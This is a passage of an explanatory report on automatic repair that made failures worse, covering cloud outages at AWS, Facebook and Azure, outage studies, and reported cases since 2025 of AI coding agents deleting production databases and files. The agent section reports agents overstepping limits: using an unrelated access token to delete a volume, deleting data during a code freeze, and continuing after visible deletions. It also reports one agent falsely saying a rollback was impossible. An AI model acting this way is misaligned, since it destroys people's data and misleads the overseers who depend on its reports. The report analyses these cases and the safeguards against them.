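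Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the actual bug was that an Enactor could not copy the old plan's name into the rollback record once the plan no longer existed. It criticizes Howard for spending twelve seconds of an hour-long talk on this. Copying the name should not have required the plan to exist, and Amazon has not explained why it did.

Engineers therefore had to restore the records by hand. They took 15 minutes to sort through hundreds of alarms, one of which pointed directly to the cause. By 12:38 AM they had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. Many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactors, so they had to repair some of them first. They restored the addresses at 2:25 AM, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

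Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five features that combined to cause the failure: several Enactors, locks, clean-up, transactions and rollback. The DynamoDB team had added each one to make the service more reliable.

After the outage, the team built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the flaw. A proof like those in Anvil, completed when the system was new, would have been valid, but it could have prevented the outage only if the team had repeated it after later changes.

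Howard also noted that most new plans came from routine adjustments, such as adding capacity, which could have waited hours. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor's plan would not have become so old, and the flaw would have stayed hidden. Because self-optimization and self-repair used the same machinery, self-optimization had made self-repair more dangerous.

### Expired leases and healthy servers taken out of use

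DynamoDB was available again after less than three hours, but the disruption to other services lasted until the afternoon.

| Time on 20 October (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore DynamoDB's addresses |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit new work for the lease manager and begin restarting it |
| 5:28 AM | All physical servers have leases again |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers begin to have more connection errors |
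| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the failing health checks |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | New virtual servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Virtual server launches return to normal |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |
| 2:20 PM | AWS's main disruption ends |

The first of these later problems affected EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and must check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on physical servers whose leases had expired.

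When DynamoDB recovered, the lease manager tried to renew a very large number of leases. Renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. As a hypothetical example, if a manager handles 100 renewals a second and each expires after 60 seconds, it can clear a queue of up to 6,000 in time. But if retries keep the queue at 20,000, each renewal waits 200 seconds and has expired by the time the manager reaches it, so the manager is fully busy but renews no leases.

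AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the lease manager, which cleared its queues.

EC2 could then launch virtual servers, but another program had a large backlog of network settings to deliver to them. The delay caused problems for AWS customers' load balancers. A health-check system tests each part of a load balancer and removes any part that fails. The system began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though both the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy.

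The next check often succeeded, so the system kept removing parts and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole Availability Zone's capacity out of a load balancer, and some customers no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. When engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 AM, all the healthy capacity returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

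Other repair systems caused similar problems that day. Failed health checks caused some servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, to shut down automatically while EC2 was still having trouble launching replacements. In Redshift, a data analysis service, software tried to replace machines whose security credentials had expired. It could not get new machines, so the affected databases got stuck mid-replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main disruption ended.

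### What Amazon changed

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors in every region because the same flaw could have appeared anywhere. According to Kazuya's transcript, it finished switching them off at 5:38 AM Pacific time on 20 October. Engineers had fixed the flaw and checked the fix by 22 October. They deployed the fix to one region by 24 October, and the automation was running again worldwide by 28 October.

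Switching the automation off was safe because the addresses already in Route 53 stayed in place. AWS could no longer add capacity automatically, but it normally adds capacity well before it needs it. This resembles the simple fallback in Sha's Simplex architecture, except that here the fallback is to change nothing.

For the longer term, Howard described dividing DynamoDB into independent copies called cells, each with its own name and DNS management, so that a similar failure would affect only one cell. The lease manager's recovery process will get a new set of tests, and the program that delivers network settings will accept less work when its queue is long.

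AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. AWS has not published the limit. In a hypothetical case, a load balancer sends traffic to 100 servers in each of three zones, and the traffic needs 180 servers. If the limit allows the load balancer to remove only one zone, the remaining 200 servers can handle the traffic.

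| Situation | Requests served without a limit | Requests served with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks wrongly fail in two zones | 56% | 100% |
| Two zones really fail | 56% | 50% |

In the false alarm, the limit keeps 200 working servers in use. In the real failure, it leaves one dead zone in service, which receives half the requests. This does little harm in the example because the 100 surviving servers could not have handled all the traffic anyway. With more spare capacity in each zone, an unnecessary limit would do more harm.

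Limiting how fast automation can remove capacity gives people time to intervene. Almost three hours passed between detecting the failing health checks and deciding to switch failover off. Automation limited to removing 10 percent of capacity an hour would have removed about 27 percent in that time.

AWS turned failover back on that same afternoon. Its report, which Gergely dates to three days after the outage, describes the limit as still in development, so failover ran for a time without the limit.

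### Facebook, September 2010

In the October 2025 outage, the automation caused the original fault. In three earlier outages, people or ordinary software bugs caused the fault, and automatic repair then made it much worse.

Facebook's website was down or hard to reach for about two and a half hours on 23 September 2010, its worst outage in more than four years. The company published an explanation the same day (Facebook, 2010). Its servers kept copies of configuration values in a cache for quick access and the master copies in databases. If a program found an invalid value in the cache, it replaced that value with the master copy, which worked as long as the master copy was valid.

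Facebook caused the original fault by changing the master copy of a value to one that programs interpreted as invalid. Every program that read the value tried to correct it by querying the same group of databases, which soon received hundreds of thousands of queries a second. Fetching the value again could not help, because the fault was in the master copy.

A second flaw kept the outage going. When an overloaded database returned an error, the program treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the copy in the cache. The next program to need that value then had to query the database too. The queries continued even after Facebook corrected the original value, because the overloaded databases kept returning errors, which led to more deletions and more queries.

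Engineers had to stop all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the whole site, and then let users back gradually. They also switched off the correction system. Facebook concluded that this system had caused far more damage than it fixed, though it did not estimate how much harm the bad value would have done alone.

### AWS, April 2011

AWS stores customers' data on virtual disks called volumes and keeps copies of each volume on several servers. If a server loses contact with the one holding a copy of its data, it treats that server as failed and searches for space to make a new copy. Normally it finds space within milliseconds.

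At 12:47 AM Pacific time on 21 April 2011, engineers upgrading a network in one Availability Zone sent its traffic to a backup network that was too small. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) explains that this cut many storage servers off from one another. After the engineers reversed the mistake and restored the connections, the servers all started searching at once for space for new copies of their data, which caused the most damaging part of the outage.

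Suppose a group of servers has free space for 200 copies. It can easily replace 100 missing copies, but if 1,000 volumes lose contact with their copies at once, there will be no space for 800 of the replacements, even though the old copies may all be intact. AWS's servers kept searching for space without waiting long enough between attempts. Customers could not read or write a volume during the search, and about 13 percent of the volumes in the zone were stuck.

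The heavy traffic also exposed a rare bug that crashed storage servers when they closed many copy requests at once. Each crash left more volumes needing new copies. These crashes caused another 5 percent of the zone's volumes to get stuck, while others recovered. The searches also overloaded the service that manages volumes for the whole region, so customers in other zones had trouble creating volumes.

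At 11:30 AM engineers found a way to stop the useless searches, and the damage stopped spreading. They then had to move spare servers from elsewhere in the region. By 12:30 PM the next day, they had restored all but 2.2 percent of the zone's volumes, but AWS could never fully recover 0.07 percent. These were among the volumes that had suffered a machine failure and had no emergency backup. AWS does not say which machines failed because of the storm of searches, but judging from its report, some probably did, in which case the automatic repair contributed to the data loss.

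Harm can also multiply when one system depends on several parts of another. At the peak of the outage, 45 percent of the databases that AWS ran in that zone without a copy elsewhere were affected, compared with 13 percent of volumes. Each database used several volumes, and one stuck volume could stop it. If every volume has an independent 13 percent chance of being stuck, a database that needs four of them has a 43 percent chance of stopping.

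AWS added spare capacity, fixed the bug that crashed the servers, and made servers wait longer between attempts. It also made them first try to reconnect with their old copies after a large interruption.

### Azure, 29 February 2012

Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, failed because of a mistake with dates. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains how the service's repair system spread the effects. Each Azure cluster had about 1,000 physical servers under one controller, and Microsoft uses IBM's word "autonomic" for some of the controller's operations.

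1. A new virtual machine had to create a security certificate valid for one year. The software calculated the end date by adding one to the year, which on leap day gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The certificate failed, and the small program that sets up the virtual machine stopped.
2. The physical server waited 25 minutes for that program and then restarted the virtual machine. After three failures, it reported that its own hardware was faulty.
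3. The controller took the server out of use and recreated its virtual machines on other servers.
4. A recreated virtual machine also needed a new certificate, so the same thing happened on the next server.

The bug alone would have stopped new virtual machines from starting, but the repair system spread the failure to virtual machines that were already running and took healthy servers out of use.

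Microsoft had anticipated this kind of spread. When the number of servers marked as faulty reached a threshold, the controller stopped moving virtual machines and called for a person to intervene. This limited how many servers were lost to the misdiagnosis. The bug took effect at 4:00 PM Pacific time on 28 February, which was midnight in the time standard Azure used. Clusters that were installing an update reached the threshold at 5:15 PM, after three waits of 25 minutes. Most applications with more than one virtual machine stayed available, though with less capacity.

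The worst moment came later, when engineers tried to repair seven clusters that were only partly updated. They prepared a special package and tested it on one server, where the virtual machines started and looked healthy, but they did not test the network connection. The package contained a networking component for a different version of the software. At 2:47 AM on 29 February, the engineers skipped the usual gradual process and installed the package on all the servers in the seven clusters at once. Every virtual machine there lost its connection, including those that had been healthy.

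This human repair was the equivalent of a plausible patch. A fair judgement of automatic repair has to compare it with the repairs tired engineers make in the middle of the night. In those seven clusters, the engineers did more damage than the automatic repair.

### Comparable reports from 2026

Of several similar cases Microsoft has published this year, the closest to an unintended change to a critical function is in a preliminary review in its *Azure status history* (2026). Azure regularly runs a job that turns off anonymous access to storage accounts, since open access can expose private data. On 2 February 2026, faulty data about which accounts to change caused the job to turn off access to some of Microsoft's own accounts, which had to stay open because virtual machines download software from them during setup. Customers in many regions then could not create or expand groups of virtual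 machines.

The job made the change its designers intended, but to the wrong accounts. Microsoft had introduced it one region at a time as a precaution, but the faulty data caused it to change accounts in every region within a short time. Engineers identified the job and disabled it at 21:18 UTC. The preliminary review gives the start of the disruption as 19:46, but a copy of a later version, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), gives it as 18:03.

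Reversing the change caused a surge of delayed work as access returned, which overwhelmed the service in the eastern United States that confirms the identity of programs. Automatic rerouting sent so many retries to a western region that the service failed there too. Engineers added capacity twice, but the backlog overwhelmed it both times. They then removed all traffic and let it return gradually, which ended the disruption at 06:05 UTC on 3 February.

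In July 2026, a repair to one optical network device disconnected a data centre in Azure's West US region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review of the outage. A program lists the devices that a repair will affect, and in this case it wrongly included every optical device carrying traffic out of the data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two redundant routes would stay open, but it examined each device separately. Removing any one device was safe, so the check approved removing them all.

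The automatic rollback system detected the failure and tried repeatedly to reverse it, but the rollback needed the network connection that the repair had cut. The outage began at 14:44 UTC. According to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, engineers started the rollback at 17:45, the network was healthy by 18:26, and all services had recovered by 19:41.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an almost six-hour disruption of AI services in Sweden on 29 September. A planned update emptied a cache at a busy time, and requests to one service rose to about 20 times their usual level. The service ran out of network connections and could not reach its database, which was healthy. Its health check required a database connection, so the platform treated the service's programs as faulty and kept restarting them. The remaining programs received even more traffic and failed the check too.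 At 15:40 UTC engineers removed the database requirement from the check, and the service recovered within 18 minutes.

Candea and colleagues found that quick, unnecessary restarts do little harm, but they restarted one component at a time on a site with working alternatives. When every copy of a program fails the same check, no healthy copies are left to take over.

Automatic repair helped in the following day's disruption. A large number of network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure, resumed delayed updates at the same time and overloaded the service that supplies their settings. Some gateways reported that they were healthy before they had received their settings, so the update moved on to their backups and both lost their connections. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, each affected gateway loaded its last working settings, using only information stored in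 the gateway itself, and reconnected without human help.

### Old information, simultaneous repairs and faulty checks

Several of these repairs relied on information that had recently gone out of date. When the slow Enactor checked, its plan was newer than the one in use. A common remedy is to repeat the check as part of the change itself. The Enactors already did this for their locks, so Route 53 would reject an update if the lock's holder had changed. A similar check on the plan's number would probably have stopped plan 110. Garen, the Kubernetes system described earlier, applies the same idea more generally.

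Other repairs did harm only when many machines attempted them at once. One Facebook program could safely query a database, and one AWS server could safely look for storage space. The risk came from thousands of machines responding to the same event by using the same shared resource. This risk depends only partly on the number of variables being managed. A company with very few kinds of setting could still be exposed if enough machines followed the same repair rule. Having machines wait for different lengths of time before retrying reduces the risk but slows recovery.

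The most common mistake was to treat a failed check as proof that the machine being checked was faulty. The fault was actually in the network in 2011, the setup software in 2012, the delivery of network settings in 2025, and the path to the database in September 2026. The number of simultaneous failures can help distinguish a faulty machine from a fault elsewhere. If each of 1,000 servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more break on the same day is about one in nine million. Ten failed checks in a day therefore suggest a shared cause, such as bad software or a broken network, which replacing servers will not fix. A threshold like Microsoft's limits damage and also marks the point at which the usual diagnosis of faulty machines is probably wrong.

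People usually stopped the harm by blocking the automation's traffic, limiting its retries, changing its health check or switching it off. This requires a way to stop the repair system that still works when the rest of the service fails, and staff who understand what the system is doing, as Brown and Patterson argued in 2001.

Most of these repairs made services unavailable rather than silently changing what the services did. Only the storage job of February 2026 clearly changed a setting that had to stay as it was, and only the 2011 outage involved permanent data loss. The selection of cases partly explains this pattern, because customers notice an outage within minutes, while a repair that disabled a backup might never appear in a public report.

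Case reports cannot show how often automatic repair does harm. AWS commits to publishing a report only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. It listed 18 reports from April 2011 to October 2025, and some major outages have nothing to do with repair. AWS attributed one in 2026 to overheating in a data centre, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. None of these companies reports how many of its automatic repairs went well.

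## Reported cases of AI agents that destroyed what they were fixing

Unlike the automation in those cloud outages, which followed rules that engineers had written in advance, AI agents choose their own repairs. Since 2025, companies and individual developers have reported several agents that deleted things they were not meant to touch. The evidence is weaker than for the cloud outages because most cases rest on a single account, from someone who had to explain a loss or defend a product.

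### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. The agent planned to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described to the newspaper two such outages, in which engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

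Amazon replied in a blog post that user error, not AI, caused the event. It said that a role (a set of access permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to the post, the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and no customers asked about it. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use), because it learns from every incident, not because this one had a big impact.

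In further replies quoted by The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". It said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, and that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Neither side denies that Kiro deleted the environment, and they largely agree about permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that these engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The two sides disagree mostly about which of these facts to call the cause.

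The accounts differ more on the second incident, which reportedly involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that something did happen internally.

"Coincidence" is a poor description of an incident in which the AI tool itself chose the destructive step, though it could be true of others. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of developers to use the tool every week, and with that much use it will be present at many incidents it did not cause. When the Financial Times later linked AI-written code to outages of Amazon's shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI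 tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. That is Amazon's own count, and calculating a rate from it would require the number of changes made with and without AI.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The most detailed account of how its data was deleted is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which its founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

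1. An agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. It was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do so it needed a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.
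4. The agent sent one deletion command, and Railway's interface for programs carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups went with it. The whole thing took nine seconds.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

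In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the token and the command. He also admits that a volume deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, while one deleted through the programming interface was gone immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The limits he describes might not have protected PocketOS, because they restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

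Reports also conflict on how much data came back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained after Railway's recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The gap most likely existed in the days before the recovery, when PocketOS was running on its old backup. Railway had kept off-site disaster backups that Crane did not know about when he wrote his post.

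Other customers may not be able to rely on those copies. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same kind of recovery after a different accidental deletion. Someone replied on the forum that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups, but it is unclear whether that person spoke for the company.

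Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was back.

### Replit

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

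The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database was impossible. LatestLY quotes his later post that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. Either way, he might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and said it "should never be possible". According to Fortune, Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking". The case is weaker evidence about repair than the other two because the explanation of what set off the deletion comes from the agent.

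### Copies that led to live files

A case from September 2026 has a clearer technical explanation, although it rests on a single Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to work only on copies. Ten of the jobs went well.

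The last required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the existing script could not refresh the old mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it out. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, here the developer's live files. The new script protected junctions at the top level but not those nested further down. It followed the nested ones and removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the stored file contents in the project's version history, and the developer had no copy on another machine.

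A user's report on Cursor's forum, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, describes a similar mistake on 13 May 2026. The user typed "sync" to an agent with administrator rights on a production server. The agent ran into a permissions problem with a folder and tried to delete it. Windows misinterpreted the quotation marks in the command and started deleting from the top of the drive, removing about 250 gigabytes. The user says the agent kept working after its own output showed the deletions.

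Cursor did answer this one, apologizing and saying its engineers knew of this kind of issue. It asked for the exact command and whether the user had let the agent run commands without approval. It advised against running the agent as an administrator on production systems and recommended manual approval for destructive commands.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a Russian news report from July (Antipov, 2026), describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

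Some reported cases may not belong in this section. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a newspaper's sources blame an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish programme. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", and nobody has said that the agent was repairing anything.

### Removing the error by removing its source

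In the clearest of these cases, the agent met an obstacle and tried to delete whatever was causing it, such as a folder with the wrong permissions or the contents of a mirror that would not refresh. The automatic patches that deleted a faulty feature to pass a test worked in the same way. Deletion removes the original error along with its source, so a check that looks only for that error will pass.

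Deleting and rebuilding is often a good repair, and cloud platforms constantly do it with failed programs. It fails when the deleted component holds the only copy of some data, and the command may look the same in both cases.

In at least three of the cases, the agent targeted something disposable that was connected to something that was not. The connection was a volume in PocketOS's case, a nested junction in the mirror and a misread quotation mark on the Windows server. None of these systems was especially large. One connection that the agent had not checked was enough to cause the damage, provided that the agent's permissions also covered what was connected.

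### What a "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and most headlines presented it the same way.

A language model generated the reply after the event, in answer to an angry customer. A model asked to explain a disaster will tend to produce a plausible explanation with an apology, whether or not the explanation matches the process that led to the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the tone to the obsequiousness of chatbots. The messages from Replit's agent were just as contrite in tone, and its statement about the rollback was false.

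People can use logs to check some parts of an agent's confession, such as which access token it used and whether anyone asked for a deletion, but not its claim that it "panicked". An early admission is still useful because the sooner people know that data is missing, the more of it they can usually save.

### Judgement, permissions or the interface

Amazon blames permissions, while Crane blames both Cursor's agent and Railway's interface, which had no confirmation step. These explanations are compatible because each cause was necessary for the loss. They matter mainly because they lead to different remedies.

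Poor judgement by the agent surely played a part, since using a key from an unrelated file to delete a disk is a bad way to fix a login problem. A better model or clearer instructions might improve that judgement, but Crane was already paying for a leading model and had written safety rules for it, and Lemkin had given explicit orders. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Better models should make these mistakes rarer, but the July case shows that a newer one could still confuse test and production.

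If permissions were at fault, the remedy is to give the agent less access. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but a person may have been less likely to do it. In the DBA-Bench experiment described earlier, human administrators made safe repairs far more often than automated systems did.

If the interface was at fault, the fix is a confirmation step or a delay. An agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can, so Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a human. The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard would have worked, assuming the reported facts are true.

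| Case | Approval by a person | Narrower permissions | Delayed deletion or a separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Probably, if the plan was visible | Yes, by Amazon's account | Might have shortened the outage |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, if the token could not delete volumes | Yes; off-site copies restored the data |
| Replit | Probably, if software had enforced it | Yes, with no access to production | Yes; the data was recoverable |
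| Claude Code mirror | Doubtful; the flaw was deep in a script | Yes, if the originals were read-only | Yes, with a copy elsewhere |
| Cursor "sync" | Doubtful; the command seemed to name one folder | Partly; an ordinary account could delete less | Yes, with a copy off the server |

Approval works best when the danger is obvious from the request. A tired reviewer could easily have approved the Windows command, which went wrong only when the computer interpreted it. Approval also takes up people's time, as the GuardedAct experiment showed.

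Limits on access are the stronger safeguard here because they don't depend on anyone spotting the mistake. But they are hard to combine with general repair, since an agent barred from the production database cannot fix it. An undo like STRATUS's or a delay like Railway's is more practical for that work, but neither helps with damage that nobody notices. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes because his customers' records had vanished. If the agent had deleted only an old archive, the 48 hours could have passed before anyone looked for it.

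## What large samples and surveys of operators show

Judging the risk of automatic repair in ordinary use requires knowing how many repairs a system makes and how many of them do harm. Companies seldom publish either number, but studies of large samples, surveys, and engineers' accounts of their own systems provide some of the missing information.

### Repairs that never make the news

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Amazon employees write that mechanisms such as health checks and load balancing prevent or mitigate "the vast majority of failures" in the public cloud. This is an insider judgement, not a count, but it is plausible because machines in large data centres fail all the time and customers rarely notice.

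*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), Justin Meza's thesis, covers seven years of operation and thousands of incidents in Facebook's data-centre networks. Facebook ran two network designs, a cluster design and a more modern one called fabric. The fabric devices had automated repair and lower incident rates. If automated repair often did serious harm, one would expect their rates to be higher. But the two designs differed in more than their repair software, so the lower rates can't be attributed to repair alone.

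*Selfheal at Webhosting*, a July 2020 blog post, is the hosting company OVHcloud's own account of how it maintains more than 15,000 servers that host almost 6 million websites. When a disk shows signs of failing, one tool stops sending customers to the server, requests a replacement disk from the data centre's staff, and reinstalls the machine. An administrator needed up to three hours to do this by hand. The tool requested more than 70 interventions in one month, a figure that counts all repairs started, whether or not they worked.

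Repairing a server by reinstalling it erases everything on it. This does little harm at OVHcloud because any data on these servers also exists elsewhere, and another machine takes over the traffic. Candea and colleagues also kept data separate from the parts of their auction site that they restarted.

A second tool runs on every server and handles software faults. According to OVHcloud's *Warden*, engineers write a small plugin for each known condition. The plugin scans the machine's state, analyses anything suspicious, and restarts a service or ends a process if necessary. Before it acts, it saves diagnostic data to a central store, so engineers can still look for the cause after the repair has removed the symptoms. Horn had put quick action ahead of diagnosis in 2001, and this is a sensible way to get both. Warden also reads the machine's state again after each action, so the next plugin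 does not work from old information.

Warden logs every action and its result, and counts how often each plugin has acted. A company could easily use such a log to work out how often its repairs succeed. Side effects would be harder to find in the log, because a plugin that restarts a service would not normally check the previous night's backup.

### Causes of 597 outages

There is a much larger public sample of failures. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news and company reports to identify 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud. The causes of 355 outages were not public. The table shows the most common causes of the other 242. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an outage can have several causes.

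| Cause | Outages | Share of the 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 21% |
| Software bug | 51 | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 14% |
| Too much load | 31 | 13% |
| Another company's or team's service | 28 | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 9% |
| Security attack | 17 | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 6% |

The study has no category for failed automatic repair and so gives no rate for it, but examples appear in several of the other categories. Gunawi and colleagues asked why services with so much spare equipment still went down. They concluded that spare equipment helps only if the system detects the failure, the software that switches to the backup has no serious bugs, and the backup itself works. They found outages caused by problems at each of these steps. Some systems never started their backup generators, and some backups failed because they ran the same faulty software as the machines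 they were replacing.

The researchers use the term "recovery storm" for repairs that create so much traffic that they cause further failures, as in the Facebook outage of 2010. These storms are one of four sources of the load problems in the table, along with surges of users, upgrades and wrong settings. If the researchers labelled them consistently, storms played a part in fewer than 31 of the 242 outages. That figure does not include failed switches to a backup.

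Self-protection also caused problems. On Google's App Engine, an automatic defence against attacks sent some users to a test for robots, and their programs responded by retrying, which made the overload worse. Software that disabled malicious applications on Facebook also shut down legitimate ones. The Facebook case was an unintended change to a working function, as was one at Dropbox, where a faulty upgrade script reinstalled live machines that held active data.

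The table's figure for human error is lower than those Brown and Patterson cited from earlier decades, which were 42 percent and more than half. Gunawi and colleagues welcomed the fall but thought that some errors had moved into the automation. The fall is also partly due to labelling, because they counted human error only when a report said so. They put a report that blamed "a configuration problem" under configuration, even if a person had typed in the wrong setting.

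Full outages made up 59 percent of the recorded impacts, data loss only about 2 percent, and stale or inconsistent data 1 percent. Like the individual outage reports, the sample would rarely have included silent damage.

### Metastable failures

Metastable failures, like the one in SREGym's hotel booking application, also happen in real services. In these failures, a system's own retries can keep it overloaded after the original cause is gone.

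A server can answer 300 requests a second. Rejecting a request takes half as much work, so it could instead reject 600 a second and answer none. Normally it gets 200 new requests a second and answers them all. The programs that send the requests have a simple form of self-repair. If a request fails, they try again a second later, up to three times. Then 600 new requests arrive in one second.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total | Answered |
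|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 (surge) | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 5 and after | 200 | 600 | 800 | 0 |

The surge ends after one second, but the server answers no more requests until engineers intervene, even though nothing is broken. Every new request now fails four times, which makes 800 attempts a second, more than the server can even reject. Engineers have to turn users away before they reach the server. It starts answering again once fewer than 150 new requests a second get through, well below the load it handled easily before. With one retry instead of three, the same server would answer half the requests in the third second and all of them from the fourth.

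In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe 22 real cases of metastable failure from 11 organizations. They drew 21 from public reports, some of which were too vague for them to be certain, and one from inside Twitter, where some of them worked. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The most common duration was four to ten hours, and one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers had to cut the load directly to end over 55 percent of the failures.

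About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35 percent were surges in load. According to Brooker (2021), Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the concept, regard the loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop. An automatic repair system that finds and reverses the trigger may therefore change nothing.

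Huang and colleagues point out that operators run their systems close to this danger because it is cheaper. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle. The risk comes from how heavily the system is loaded, and a small system with a few badly chosen settings can have it too.

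Metastable failures probably make up a small share of all failures but a much larger share of the worst ones. Huang (2022) says in conference slides that the team searched more than 600 public reports, so the 21 cases are at most 3.5 percent of them. But metastable failures accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade, or 27 percent.

### A survey of 184 practitioners

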